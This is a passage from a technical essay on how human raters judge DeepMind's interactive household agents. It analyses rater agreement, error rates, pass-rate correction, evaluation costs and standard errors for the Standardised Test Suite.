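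The 2020 raters had to reject lucky guesses when they judged a setter. If the setter typed "lift the blue teddy bear" without first looking for one, the instruction counted as a failure even if the room contained a blue teddy. The rater could check this because the clip showed everything that the setter's camera had pointed at, but it couldn't show whether the agent had recognised a teddy in view. The agent without vision succeeded as setter in 17.8% of episodes because, according to the team, many valid instructions don't depend on what is in the room.

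### What the time marker adds

Besides the verdict, the rater's marker records when the success happened. The team used this to plot how quickly each agent completes its tasks. Let *N* be the number of continuations and *T* the time until the success marker in a continuation that succeeded. The curve is

F(*t*) = (number of successes with *T* ≤ *t*) / *N*.

The curve starts at zero, rises as more continuations succeed, and ends at the agent's pass rate. Any earlier point shows what the pass rate would have been with a shorter deadline. The curve can't show the pass rate for a longer deadline, because the recording stops.

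A higher curve can mean that an agent is faster or only that it succeeds more often. Suppose one agent completes 30% of its continuations within ten seconds and 60% by the end, while another completes 40% and 80%. The second agent's curve is higher throughout, but both agents made half of their successes within ten seconds, so they are equally fast when they succeed. Dividing each curve by its final height separates speed from success rate.

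*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports that many of the better agents were also faster, and suggests that these agents may be less clumsy or better at finding their way around. In the November 2022 experiments, the agent trained on human judgements completed more scenarios, and took less time, than the agent trained by imitation alone. The team found the same in live play, where it measured the time from the setter's instruction to when the setter judged the task complete. The difference was largest for instructions that required movement.

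The marker therefore captures some of the clumsiness that the verdict misses, since an agent that drops the book four times takes longer. It doesn't capture damage, because an agent that knocks over a lamp and keeps walking loses no time, and one that takes care to go around it will look slower. Raters also sometimes put the marker at the wrong moment, so small differences between curves mean little.

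### Marks of progress and regression

The progress and regression marks that the team used for training are more detailed than success labels. Raters placed about 14 marks in each five-minute episode, or about four per instruction.

The written guidance also covered more than success. Its examples of negative events include saying random words and knocking over other objects. The marks therefore reflect partial progress and damage, which the success label leaves out.

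Raters' positive and negative marks don't make a good test score. If the instruction is to put a tissue roll in the bathtub, an agent that picks it up and drops it five times could receive five positive and five negative marks, while one that carries it straight there might receive two positive ones. You can't tell from the number of marks or the balance between them whether the roll ended up in the tub. Raters also choose which moments to mark, so a thorough rater produces more marks than a hurried one from the same recording.

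The team also acknowledges that raters may mark a necessary step as a regression if it looks like a setback, such as taking apart a tower to get at the block underneath. Raters tend to judge what is happening at the moment, and the training method gives every mark equal importance, so the agent may learn to avoid such steps. A verdict on the finished task doesn't have this problem.

### Side-by-side comparison

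Researchers who train language models often show a person two outputs and ask which is better. They usually turn these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which each output has a value *U*, and the probability that a person prefers A to B is 1/(1 + e^(−(*U*(A) − *U*(B)))). This probability is 50% if the values are equal and 73% if A's value is higher by 1.

DeepMind's team decided against comparing two interactions for its training data because free interactions in the Playhouse usually differ in their rooms, conversations and tasks. Judging whether building a tower in one house went better than finding a duck in another is much harder than comparing two summaries of the same article. Starting both interactions from the same state would help, but long ones soon diverge. The team kept the Bradley–Terry model but applied it to two moments of the same episode, treating a positive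 mark between them as a preference for the later moment.

The objection is weaker for the STS, where every agent starts from the same state with the same instruction. A rater could watch two agents attempt the candle scenario and say which did better. Such comparisons would distinguish a clean success from a clumsy one and a near miss from no attempt, so they could tell apart two agents that both almost always succeed or both almost always fail.

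Comparing pairs of recordings would also have disadvantages. A preference doesn't show whether either agent did what the setter asked, since both may have failed. Each judgement requires two recordings, and the number of possible pairs grows quickly, reaching 190 for 20 agents. Researchers could compare each new agent with one fixed agent instead, but the scores would be relative to that agent. A pass rate is easier to interpret, and researchers can calculate one for a new agent without anybody watching the old agents again.

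### Graded scales

A third alternative is to let raters give a grade, as DeepMind had tried with the height of the line. In November 2022, the team gave the arbitrary choice of scale as a further reason to avoid numerical grades in training. Nothing in the task determines whether a book on the wrong chair deserves 0.4 or 0.7.

Raters may apply a scale more consistently if each grade has a definition. *WorldSimProbe* (Co, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used such a scale to test world models, which are programs that generate video of what would happen if a robot made a given series of movements. Three raters watched each of 750 generated videos next to a simulator recording of the robot making the same movements, and graded the match from 1 to 5. A 1 or 2 meant that the robot in the video did not follow the movements. A 3 meant that it did, even if the objects around it behaved differently. A 4 or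 5 meant that both the robot and the objects matched the recording, with 5 being the closer match.

These grades measure how faithful the video is, not whether the robot succeeded at a task. In 250 of the 750 cases, the robot made movements taken from a different task and never succeeded at its own. A video that showed this accurately could still earn a 5. Raters could also compare the video with a recording of the correct outcome, which raters of household instructions lack. The first set of STS scenarios comes with a recording of a human solution, but an agent can also succeed in a different way.

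Co and colleagues averaged the three grades for each video. They used this average to test whether an automatic score ranked the videos in the same order as people did. To compare people with a trained model that output only yes or no, they converted the average to a binary label, counting 3 or more as yes. Another passage of their supplement gives the rule as more than 3. The two rules give different labels to a video that all three raters graded 3, the grade defined for videos where the robot followed its movements.

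Averaging the grades before applying the cutoff can also overrule the majority. Grades of 5, 2 and 2 average 3, so the video passes under the first version of the rule, although two of the three raters judged that the robot had not followed its movements. Grades of 3, 3 and 2 average 2.67, so the video fails, although two raters judged that the robot had. A majority vote on yes-or-no answers would have reversed both results.

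## How often raters agree and how often they are wrong

When several people label the same recording, researchers can measure agreement, which is how often the raters give the same label, and accuracy, which is how often a rater's label matches one the researchers already trust. Raters who agree can still be wrong. For instance, they may all miscount the candles in a room if one candle never came into the camera's view. Two raters may also disagree about whether a ball is "near" a box without either having made a mistake.

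DeepMind's team measured agreement in the Playroom in 2020 and accuracy in the Playhouse in 2022.

### Agreement with the majority

For the 2020 tests, the team collected several labels for some recordings. It treated the majority label as correct, counted a tie as a failure, and calculated what share of the individual labels matched the resulting label. The main text of *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* gives this share as 87.56% for recordings of human solvers and 91.88% for human setters.

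A table in the appendix has these two figures the other way round, and the table is probably right. The agent without vision nearly always failed as solver, so its solver recordings should have been easy to agree on. This fits the table, which gives the agent 98.22% as solver and 87.69% as setter. The figures below follow the table. "Balanced" is the average of two match rates, one for recordings with a success majority and one for recordings with a failure majority.

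| Who acted | Success rate as solver | Solver labels matching majority | Balanced | Setter labels matching majority | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human players | over 90% | 91.88% | 88.24% | 87.56% | 86.89% |
| Best agent | 57.02% | 88.05% | 86.32% | 88.30% | 86.38% |
| Same, trained without setter replay | 46.80% | 89.51% | 87.70% | 88.61% | 86.87% |
| Imitation with auxiliary tasks | 37.28% | 90.30% | 88.11% | 87.29% | 85.26% |
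| Imitation only | 20.12% | 94.08% | 89.90% | 88.13% | 87.80% |
| Imitation only, no vision | 2.27% | 98.22% | 84.33% | 87.69% | 84.05% |
| Imitation only, no language | under 5% | 98.01% | 86.07% | 97.91% | 89.90% |

The table doesn't give the number of raters per episode, but the rule for ties suggests that some episodes had an even number. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports an average of 1.2 raters per episode for the progress marks of November 2022, so most of those episodes had only one rater.

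The number matters because each label helps to form the majority that the team then compares it with. Suppose three raters ignore the recording and flip coins. There are eight equally likely patterns of labels. In two of them all three raters agree, so every label matches the majority. In the other six the raters split two to one, so two labels out of three match. The expected match rate is

(2/8) × 1 + (6/8) × (2/3) = 75%.

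If three raters judged each episode, they would match their own majority 75% of the time on average even if they answered by coin flip. With five raters the figure would be 69%, and a single rater would always match.

This effect raises the match rate only slightly when raters are accurate. If each of three raters is right 85% of the time and they make mistakes independently, all three give the same label with probability 0.85³ + 0.15³ = 61.75%. The match rate is then 0.6175 + 0.3825 × (2/3), or about 87%, which is close to the lower of the two figures for human players.

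The rate at which two raters agree is easier to interpret. If each episode had two or three labels and a share *A* of the labels matched the majority for their episode, then two raters picked at random for the same episode agreed with probability 2*A* − 1. Under that assumption, the rate is 84% for human solvers and 75% for human setters, so two people judging whether a setter had given a valid instruction disagreed on one recording in four.

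The team said raters may disagree because the instruction is ambiguous, or because a rater misread it or stopped paying attention. In 2020 it did not try to separate these two causes.

### Correcting for chance

Agreement is also easy to reach when nearly all recordings deserve the same label. Someone who labelled every human instruction-following episode "success" without watching would have been right 93.27% of the time. Labelling every solver recording of the agent without vision "failure" would have been right about 97.7% of the time, while raters who watched the recordings matched the majority label 98.22% of the time.

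Cohen's kappa is a common way to correct for this when there are two raters. It is defined as

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is how often the raters agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree if each gave out labels at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. If both raters say "success" 93.27% of the time, *p*ₑ is 0.9327² + 0.0673² = 87.4%. Agreement on 90% of recordings would then give a kappa of only 0.2. If each rater labelled half of the recordings as successes, *p*ₑ would be 50% and the same 90% would give 0.8.

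*Hippo* (2026) reports raw agreement and kappa for a similar job. Two annotators checked 200 recorded runs of agents doing tasks on websites. The benchmark's own evaluator had accepted every run, and the annotators judged whether the agent had really succeeded or had been lucky. They agreed on 195 runs (97.5%), with a kappa of 0.95, which implies that chance agreement was about 50%. If one answer had been as common as success is among human players in the Playroom, the same 97.5% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8.

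Neither *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* nor *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports a kappa, but the table allows a rough estimate for human solvers. If each recording had two or three labels and 93% of recordings had a success majority, the two solver figures imply that labels matched the majority on about 92% of the successes and 84% of the failures. In that case, 87% of all labels were "success", and two raters would agree by chance 78% of the time. They actually agreed about 84% of the time, which gives a Fleiss' kappa (the version for more than two raters) of about 0.27. If the team had chosen recordings for repeat labelling so that only 80% had a success majority, the same calculation would give about 0.5.

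When failures are rare, a few disputed recordings are enough to lower kappa, because nearly all the agreement on the other recordings counts as chance. A kappa as low as 0.27 therefore wouldn't show that the raters were careless.

Balanced accuracy deals with the problem differently, by giving successes and failures equal weight however common they are. A rater who always says "success" gets every success right and every failure wrong, which averages to 50%. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023) tests trained models against human success labels, and reports balanced accuracy because its test episodes can be heavily unbalanced. *FailBench* (2026), which tests how well models recognise failures in robot videos, reports it because plain accuracy would reward a model for guessing the more common answer.

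The Playroom team also used balanced accuracy to compare a trained model with people. Additional human ratings reached 90.24%, averaged over recordings of human players and of several agents. The correct label for each episode was again the majority vote, so this figure is closer to a measure of agreement than of accuracy. It is unclear from the paper whether the additional ratings also counted towards the majority.

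Matching a majority tends to be easier than matching another individual, because a vote removes some individual mistakes. For example, *ANIMASK* (2026), which tests language models at role play in simulated stories, had people label 300 actions. On one label, the annotators agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.51, while an automatic judge agreed with their majority at 0.71. This doesn't show that the judge is more reliable than a person, because nobody compared a single annotator with a majority formed by others.

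### Reference episodes

To measure accuracy for the STS, the team kept a set of reference episodes, recordings for which it already had a label it trusted. The software served these to raters at random. A rater's labels on the reference episodes yield two numbers:

- Sensitivity is the share of true successes that the rater labels as successes.
- Specificity is the share of true failures that the rater labels as failures.

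Raters achieved a balanced accuracy of close to 90%. Balanced accuracy is the average of their accuracy on successful episodes and their accuracy on failed ones. The team concluded that rating errors added little variance to its results. It also used the reference episodes to check that label quality wasn't declining over time.

*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* doesn't explain who decided on the true labels or how difficult the reference episodes were, and both affect how to interpret the 90%. Researchers who want labels they can trust may pick recordings where the answer is obvious, and raters would do worse on the rest. For an instruction such as "Break the plate on the table?", probably no one could decide on a true label without first writing a rule about impossible requests.

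A balanced accuracy of 90% also doesn't show which kind of error is more common. It could describe a rater with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a lenient rater with 99% sensitivity and 81% specificity, or a strict one with 81% and 99%.

### A review of 100 failures

The team also checked for rater errors directly by having people attempt the STS scenarios and reviewing a random sample of 100 attempts that raters had labelled as failures. It attributed 59 of these to the player and 41 to the rater.

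In the largest group, 25 recordings, the player did not attempt the task. In another 19, the player was imprecise, for example by not rotating an object all the way or placing it so that it fell off. Thirteen players ran out of time, and two couldn't control the avatar.

Of the 41 cases traced to raters, 11 were plain mistakes in which the rater marked a success as a failure. In 15, the rater was rigid about what counted as completion, as when raters rejected the rows because a potted plant had toppled. The other 15 were ambiguous, often because of a shade of pink or off-white or the number of objects.

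Of the 41 cases, 30 came from differences in standards or from unclear evidence, and 11 came from slips. A second rater would catch many of the slips, but one who is just as strict about potted plants would confirm the first rater's verdict. A written rule about whether plants have to stand upright would address that problem.

The review covered only recordings labelled as failures. Nobody checked a sample of the successes for failures the rater had missed. The review therefore provides evidence about sensitivity but not about specificity. A rater who labelled every recording a success would have produced no failures to review and would have appeared to make no errors.

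### Why average players score 73%

People averaged about 73% on the STS, even though its scenarios come from episodes between two people. If the 100 recordings were typical of all the failures, the remaining 27 points can be divided in the proportions the review found.

| Reason for the failure label | Recordings out of 100 | Points of the missing 27 |
|---|---|---|
| No attempt | 25 | 6.8 |
| Imprecise player | 19 | 5.1 |
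| Out of time | 13 | 3.5 |
| Trouble with the controls | 2 | 0.5 |
| Rigid rater | 15 | 4.1 |
| Ambiguous case | 15 | 4.1 |
| Rater's mistake | 11 | 3.0 |

Correcting only the plain mistakes would raise the human score to 76%. Counting all 41 failures that the team traced to raters as successes would raise it to 84%. Also excluding the recordings in which the player made no attempt would raise it to about 90%.

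These corrections all go in one direction because the review covered only errors in that direction. If one in twenty of the labelled successes was really a failure, the 84% would fall to about 80%.

The team also reports, without showing the data, that expert players can score close to 100%. This suggests that nearly all the scenarios are possible and that raters rarely mark experts' successes as failures. If raters failed one true success in ten regardless of what it looked like, even a perfect player would score only 90%. Presumably an expert puts the plant upright in the middle of the shelf, where the success is clear even to a strict rater, so most rating errors fall on untidy or borderline attempts.

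In 2020, human players had scored over 90% both as setters and as solvers. Several differences between the tests could account for the drop to 73%:

- The 2020 recordings were ordinary episodes, which a live setter could end once satisfied. In the STS, players attempted selected scenarios, some of which had tight deadlines.
- Tasks in the Playhouse took longer. Human solvers needed an average of 39 seconds per instruction there, according to *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, compared with 28 seconds in the Playroom.
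- When the setter asked for an action rather than an answer, the 2020 rule let a solver fail first and succeed later. The 2022 rule did not.
- The 2020 score weighted each kind of task by how often it occurred in the human data. Lifting something made up roughly one episode in seven and arranging objects about one in forty. The STS gave all 16 categories the same weight, so difficult kinds of task such as arranging counted for more.

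Neither paper tests these explanations separately, so nobody can tell how much of the gap each one explains.

Success rates also depend on whether a person or a program judges the episode. In the 2020 scripted probe tasks, a program judged success, and human players succeeded 93% of the time at lifting an object but only 65% of the time at putting one object near another. The program required the two objects to be within a metre of each other and didn't tell players whether they had met this criterion. The task was simple, and in the same kind of room human raters passed more than 90% of solvers.

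By May 2022 the team's agents had roughly reached the human average on the STS. If the review is representative, that average includes about 7% of recordings in which the person did nothing. An agent that scores 73% matches the average of a group that includes people who weren't trying, but still scores well below a practised person who is paying attention.

### What label errors do to a pass rate

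The effect of label errors on a pass rate can be calculated. Let θ be the agent's true success rate, *q*₁ the raters' sensitivity and *q*₀ their specificity. The agent truly succeeds in a share θ of its recordings, and raters pass a share *q*₁ of those. It fails in the remaining 1 − θ, and raters wrongly pass a share 1 − *q*₀ of those. The observed pass rate is the sum:

*p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ).

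*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses this formula for language models that grade answers, and it applies to human raters in the same way. Collecting the terms in θ gives

*p* = (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1)θ + (1 − *q*₀).

With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.9, this becomes *p* = 0.8θ + 0.1. An agent that truly succeeds 60% of the time gets an observed pass rate of 58%, and one that truly succeeds 70% of the time gets 66%, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 8. An agent that never succeeds scores 10%, and one that always succeeds scores 90%.

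In this example, rating errors raise the scores of agents whose true success rate is below 50% and lower the scores of those above it. This crossover point rises if raters are more lenient. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of correct ones. Its measured pass rate is *p* = 0.6θ + 0.3, where θ is the true rate, so it overstates every true rate below 75%.

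The factor that shrinks the gaps between agents, *q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1, is twice the balanced accuracy minus one. Raters with 90% balanced accuracy therefore turn a 10-point gap into 8 points whether they are lenient, strict or neither, but their leniency does change the scores. If an agent's true success rate is 73%, even-handed raters, who label 90% of successes and 90% of failures correctly, would give it 68%. Lenient raters, who label 99% of successes and 81% of failures correctly, would give it 77%, and strict raters, with those two rates swapped, would give it 59%. Balanced accuracy alone is enough to work out how much the labels shrink the differences between agents, but in this example it leaves an 18-point range for the score.

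A rule for combining labels can make a group of raters strict even if the individuals aren't. Under the 2020 rule, a tie counted as a failure, so a recording with two raters passed only if both said "success". If each rater has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity and they err independently, the pair has a sensitivity of 0.9² = 81% and a specificity of 1 − 0.1² = 99%. Balanced accuracy stays at 90%, but nearly all of the errors are now missed successes. With a third rater to break ties, both sensitivity and specificity would be 97%.

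When the error rates are known, the formula can be turned round to recover the true rate:

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1).

Since 1978, epidemiologists have used this correction, named after Rogan and Gladen, to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends estimating the two error rates from a calibration set, in which each item has both the judge's label and a trusted one. The STS reference episodes are such a set. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.9, the correction would raise the human average from 73% to (0.73 − 0.1)/0.8 = 79%.

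The correction divides by 0.8, which magnifies any random error in the observed rate by a quarter, and it relies on error rates that are themselves estimates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites work from epidemiology showing that the corrected figure can be further from the truth, on average, than the uncorrected one. The variance of the correction grows with 1/(*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1)², so the correction becomes very unstable as raters approach guessing. The corrected 79% also differs from the 84% obtained by passing all 41 disputed recordings, because the two calculations make different assumptions about which labels were wrong.

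### When errors change a ranking

If sensitivity and specificity are the same for every agent, and raters do better than guessing, rater errors can change the pass rates but not the ranking, because the observed pass rate rises with the true one. The errors do shrink the gaps between agents, which makes a small gap harder to tell from sampling noise.

The STS helps keep error rates equal across agents because all agents attempt the same scenarios, so an ambiguous shade of pink comes up equally often for each. Assigning recordings to raters at random would also prevent one agent from getting all the strict raters.

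Random distribution doesn't help if one agent's failures are harder to see. Suppose two agents have to count the candles in an L-shaped room. The first walks around the whole room and sometimes miscounts. Its camera has shown the rater every candle, so the rater can catch the error. The second looks at half of the room and guesses, and the rater, who has seen only that half, often can't tell that the answer is wrong. Say that the first agent truly succeeds 60% of the time and the second 56%, and that raters have 90% sensitivity for both but a specificity of 90% for the first and only 80% for the second. Their observed pass rates are

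- first agent: 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 58.0%
- second agent: 0.9 × 0.56 + 0.2 × 0.44 = 59.2%

The worse agent ranks higher. More recordings would not fix this, because the error is the same every time.

The 2020 table gives some evidence that raters find certain players' failures harder to judge than others. About 99% of labels matched the majority when the agent without vision failed as solver, compared with about 84% when human solvers failed. These estimates, derived from the table's figures, assume that recordings with several labels had the usual share of successes, and the majority can be wrong. The tie rule also contributes to the difference, because it counts every evenly split recording as a failure, and half of the labels on such a recording don't match. The direction of the difference still makes sense, because an agent that can't see usually fails in an obvious way, while a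 person who fails has often put the right object almost in the right place.

If this holds for agents in general, competent ones benefit from it. For example, if a weak agent truly succeeds 20% of the time and a strong one 60%, and raters have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity for both, the observed rates are 26% and 58%, a gap of 32 points. If sensitivity stays the same but raters catch 99% of the weak agent's failures and only 84% of the strong one's, the observed rates are 18.8% and 60.4%. That gap is about 42 points, slightly more than the true 40. Rater errors that differ between agents can therefore exaggerate progress as well as hide it.

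Raters' standards can also shift between tests. The team scored over 500 agents on the STS, and a new agent's labels may come months after those of the agent it is compared with. If two agents each succeed 60% of the time, but specificity falls from 90% to 85% before raters see the second, the second will score 60% instead of 58%. Reference episodes can reveal this drift because their true labels stay fixed.

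Sensitivity and specificity could also show whether raters miss more of one agent's failures than another's, if they were calculated separately for weak agents, strong agents and people. The reference set would have to include recordings of all three. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* gives one balanced figure for all of them together.

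## What an evaluation costs and how precise its score is

Rater errors would distort a pass rate even if the team could label an unlimited number of recordings. With a limited number, chance adds more error, which the team can only reduce by using more of people's time. The time available therefore limits how small a difference between two agents the STS can detect.

### Hours per agent

The team evaluated each agent live in an average of about 2,200 five-minute episodes, and setters gave an average of 3.5 instructions per episode. According to *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, evaluating an agent on the 1,600 continuations in the STS took less than a sixth of the human hours needed for live evaluation. With the STS, the team also needed 25% fewer annotators and evaluated 5.5 times as many agents per month.

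The paper doesn't give totals in hours. The figures in this table are arithmetic from the numbers above:

| | Live evaluation | STS |
|---|---|---|
| Items judged per agent | 7,700 instructions | 1,600 continuations |
| Human hours per agent | 183 | at most 31 |
| Seconds per item | 86 | at most 69 |

On these figures, most of the time saved comes from judging fewer items. Live evaluation has 4.8 times as many items as the STS, and each takes 1.25 times as long, so it takes six times as long in total. A live evaluation with only 1,600 instructions would have taken about 38 hours, not much longer than the STS.

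The saving may be larger, since the team wrote "over" six. If 25% fewer annotators evaluated 5.5 times as many agents, each annotator evaluated 7.3 times as many. If annotators also worked the same hours under both methods, an STS evaluation took about 25 hours, or 56 seconds per continuation. The smaller number of items would still account for most of the saving.

The team instead attributed the lower cost to the rater's ability to skip through a recording, whereas a live setter has to think of an instruction and then wait for the agent. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* describes human play in which carrying out the instructions took only about 155 of the 300 seconds in an episode. Setters presumably spent much of the remaining time looking around and deciding what to ask.

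Given this advantage, 69 seconds per continuation is surprisingly long. The total may include second ratings, reference episodes or pauses between recordings, but the paper doesn't explain what the factor of six covers.

The 2020 tests used many more labels. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* reports on the order of 10,000 labelled recordings per agent. Watching that many 60-second clips once at normal speed would take 167 hours. The team also collected 27,895 live episodes with four agents, or about 7,000 per agent. Each live episode took the time of both a setter and a rater.

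If each of the more than 500 agents tested on the STS had the full 1,600 continuations, raters produced at least 800,000 labels. Labeling 500 agents would take up to 15,300 hours, or about eight and a half years for one person working 1,800 hours a year. Evaluating the same 500 agents live, at the usual size, would have taken that person 51 years.

### Costs outside the hourly figures

The papers don't give enough information to convert these hours into money. The 2020 raters were contractors paid a fixed hourly rate, but the team didn't publish that rate, the number of raters, or how long it took to train them.

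The STS has two fixed costs that live evaluation doesn't have: choosing the scenarios, and building and maintaining the software that restores saved states. The team gives no figure for either, but considers the first justifiable because it arises only when researchers create a new version.

Whether the work on scenarios and software is worthwhile depends on how many agents a laboratory tests. Compared with live evaluation at its usual size, the STS saves at least 153 hours per agent. If the scenarios and software took 1,000 hours, the STS would make up for that time after seven agents, or somewhat later if an engineer's hour costs more than a rater's. DeepMind passed that point long ago, but a laboratory with three agents to compare would do better with live evaluation.

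Each new version also adds rating work for every agent tested if researchers want to keep the old scores comparable. The harder set from *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* needs 1,620 labels per agent, so testing an agent on both sets takes 3,220 labels, or up to 61 hours of rating.

Outside researchers could not avoid the fixed costs by reusing the suite, because DeepMind had not released its parts. DeepMind's raters also worked on platforms tied to the company's internal systems. The published instructions of the harder set can't be used as a test without the rooms they refer to. DeepMind's web post of May 2022, also called *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, offers other researchers the methodology and system design but doesn't announce a release of code, data or the environment.

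As a result, other laboratories couldn't check DeepMind's scores or add their own agents to the ranking.

### Ten continuations are not ten independent tests

The standard error of a pass rate is roughly how far the rate would typically move if researchers repeated the whole evaluation. For *N* independent labels and a pass rate *p*, it is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*).

With 1,600 labels and a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is 1.25 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side, so it would run from about 47.5% to 52.5%.

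This naive standard error is too small for the STS because the labels come in groups of ten. If a scenario requires the agent to arrange four objects in a square, a weak agent will probably fail all ten times. After the first few failures, the researchers learn little from the remaining continuations about how the agent would do on other requests.

The size of the correction depends on how much of the variation between labels comes from differences between scenarios. Let σ_b² be the variance of the agent's success probability from one scenario to another, and σ_w² the variance between repeated continuations of the same scenario. With *n* scenarios and *m* continuations of each, the variance of the pass rate is

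Var = σ_b²/*n* + σ_w²/(*nm*).

The share of the total variance that comes from differences between scenarios is the intraclass correlation, ρ = σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²). For success labels the total variance is *p*(1 − *p*), and substituting this into the formula gives

Var = (*p*(1 − *p*)/(*nm*)) × (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

The last factor, called the design effect, is 1 if all scenarios are equally hard for the agent. It is *m* if the agent either always passes or always fails each scenario, in which case ten continuations of each scenario give no more precise a score than one.

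The team didn't report ρ for the STS. As an illustration, if ρ were 0.4, the design effect would be 1 + 9 × 0.4 = 4.6, and the standard error would be 1.25 × √4.6 = 2.7 points. The 1,600 labels would carry as much information as about 350 independent ones, and the confidence interval would run from about 45% to 55%.

This value of ρ is plausible, judging by other kinds of agents. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) had language-model agents answer the same questions repeatedly, usually 64 times. On GAIA, a set of questions that call for reasoning and tools such as web search, ρ ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. On FRAMES, where agents combine facts from several documents, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.71. On the STS, the GAIA range would give standard errors between 2.4 and 3.5 points. The ρ for household tasks could fall outside the GAIA range, since a robot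 can fumble its grip, a source of randomness that question answering lacks.

Using the naive formula is a common mistake. Even Mustahsan and colleagues recommend it for confidence intervals before they introduce the version with two variances. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small. In the STS example, the naive figure is 53% too small. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing evaluation scores, mentions cases where the corrected standard error is more than three times the naive one. With ten continuations per scenario, this ratio can't exceed √10, or about 3.2.

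DeepMind may have made the same mistake. Its error bars for the STS show the "standard error across all continuations", which sounds like the naive formula. For the 2020 tests, DeepMind reported a 95% interval of ±0.89 points around the best agent's 57.02%. The naive formula gives that interval for about 12,000 recordings, roughly the number collected. The formula may have been adequate in 2020 if most recordings started from different human episodes.

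The right standard error also depends on what the score is meant to measure. If researchers only want to know how often an agent passes these 160 scenarios, the choice of scenarios adds no error, so only σ_w²/(*nm*) remains and the standard error falls to about 1 point. If they want to know how the agent would do on similar requests, the standard error is 2.7 points. That figure is approximate for the first set, because the team picked its scenarios by hand. It suits the harder set better, since that set was drawn at random.

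### Comparing two agents on the same scenarios

The team mainly used the STS to decide which of two agents was better, and it is more precise for this than for scoring a single agent. Suppose agent A passes three scenarios 10, 5 and 0 times out of ten, and agent B passes them 10, 7 and 1 times. Each agent's results cover nearly the whole range, so its average would depend heavily on which scenarios the researchers had chosen. The differences between the agents are only 0, 2 and 1. Subtracting within each scenario removes most of the variation caused by difficulty, because a scenario that is hard for one agent is usually hard for the other.

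Let *r* be the correlation between the two agents' success probabilities across scenarios. If both agents have the same σ_b² and σ_w², the variance of the difference between their pass rates is

Var = 2(1 − *r*)σ_b²/*n* + 2σ_w²/(*nm*).

With pass rates near 50% and ρ = 0.4, σ_b² is 0.10 and σ_w² is 0.15. If each agent had its own randomly chosen scenarios, *r* would be zero and the standard error of the difference would be 3.8 points. If both agents ran the same scenarios, with an assumed *r* of 0.8, it would be 2.1 points. Without pairing, the team would need over three times as many scenarios to get the same standard error. A 5-point gap between two agents would be convincing only in the paired analysis.

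*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for such comparisons, including one for data that are both paired and clustered. A simple alternative is to calculate the difference for each scenario, then repeatedly draw 160 scenarios at random with replacement, keeping all ten continuations of each, and see how much the average difference varies. McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend for paired results, fits the STS less well. It counts the pairs in which one agent succeeded and the other failed, but there is no natural way to pair one agent's ten continuations of a scenario with the other's.

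Live evaluation can't use pairing because setters make different requests of each agent, but it compensates with a large number of judgements. If its 7,700 judgements were independent, the standard error of the difference between two agents would be 0.8 points. If the STS used the 183 hours of a live evaluation to cover six times as many scenarios, its standard error would fall from 2.1 points to about 0.85. On these assumptions, the two methods are about equally precise per hour.

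However, this comparison makes live evaluation look better than it is. Instructions from the same setter or in the same house are not independent, so the true standard error is higher than 0.8. Setters also tended to give weaker agents easier instructions, and collecting more episodes would not reduce the resulting error.

When a team tests many agents on the same scenarios, the highest score is likely to be partly luck. Suppose the team had tested 500 equally good agents, each with a true pass rate of 50% on the 160 scenarios. Each agent's score would vary between repeated runs with a standard error of about 1 point, and the best of the 500 scores would be about 3 points too high on average. The team's agents differed widely in quality, so the effect on its top score was probably smaller. Researchers can remove this error by recording ten new continuations per scenario for the top-scoring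 agent, which would take up to 31 hours to rate.

Researchers would need new scenarios to find out whether hundreds of design decisions had gradually fitted the agents to these 160. Fresh continuations of the same scenarios would not show this.

### More scenarios, more continuations or more ratings

A laboratory with more rating time can add scenarios, record more continuations of each, or have several people rate each continuation. The table shows the effect each option would have if ρ is 0.4, *r* is 0.8, the pass rate is near 50%, and raters independently mislabel 10% of successes and 10% of failures. The last two columns are standard errors in percentage points.

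| Scenarios | Continuations of each | Ratings of each continuation | Labels per agent | One agent's pass rate | Difference between two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 10 | 1 | 1,600 | 2.68 | 2.09 |
| 320 | 5 | 1 | 1,600 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| 1,600 | 1 | 1 | 1,600 | 1.25 | 1.46 |
| 320 | 10 | 1 | 3,200 | 1.90 | 1.48 |
| 160 | 20 | 1 | 3,200 | 2.59 | 1.85 |
| 160 | 10 | 2 | 3,200 | 2.63 | 1.95 |

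A fixed number of labels is always better spread over more scenarios. Mustahsan and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the variance formula, because when *nm* is fixed, the second term stays the same and only the first can shrink. They recommend adding trials only when no more tasks are available.

Their rule leaves out the cost of finding new scenarios. Let *c* be the time it takes to curate one scenario, divided by the number of agents that will use it, and let *l* be the time per label. The most efficient number of continuations for measuring a single agent's pass rate is then

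*m* = √((*c*/*l*) × (σ_w²/σ_b²)).

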